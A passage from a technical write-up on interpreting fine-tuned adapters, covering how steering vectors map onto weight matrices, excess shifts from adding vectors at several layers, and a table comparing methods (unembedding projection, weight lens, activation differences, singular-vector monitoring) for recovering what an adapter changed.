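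A residual-stream vector can go into an output or down matrix, but not directly into a query or value matrix. Paul's untrained adapters broke this rule, which may be one reason they made the model incoherent.

Converting the average shifts from several layers causes a further problem, because each layer's shift already includes what earlier layers passed on. When Amjith and colleagues added a student's average shift to every token of the base model, the base model's representations of images moved 211% as far towards the student's trait as they had in the student. The researchers attribute the excess partly to later layers responding to vectors added earlier, and partly to measuring the shifts on text, where they were larger than on images. Storing these vectors in an adapter would produce a similar excess. Adding the vector at only one layer avoids the double counting, as does using only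 what each matrix itself contributes.

### What each method needs and how to check it

The table includes Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which also starts from write directions. Every method needs the adapter and the base model, so the second column lists only additional requirements.

| Method | Also needs | Recovers | Check for a false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection through the unembedding matrix | nothing | words that output, down or value updates may promote | look for the same words in adapters without the behaviour |
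| Weight lens | candidate words; neutral adapters to detect whether a trait exists | a trait that a word or phrase can name | compare the score with those of neutral adapters |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | thousands of labelled adapters; running the fine-tuned model | the answer to one trained question | try adapters of other kinds whose answers are known |
| Monitoring of singular vectors | ordinary conversations; running the fine-tuned model | conversations with unusual activations | run the base model on the flagged conversations |
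| Multiplication by the mean input | sample text | the shared component of each matrix's output | use other text, and compare with individual inputs |
| Sparse autoencoder on shifts | activations of both models on a large body of text | recurring directions in the shifts | compare with random directions and a second autoencoder |
| Activation differences | activations of both models on unrelated text | the subject of narrow fine-tuning | repeat with an adapter trained on something else |
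| Conversion of a vector into a weight update | the mean input | an adapter that imitates a steering vector | measure the shift on inputs far from the mean |
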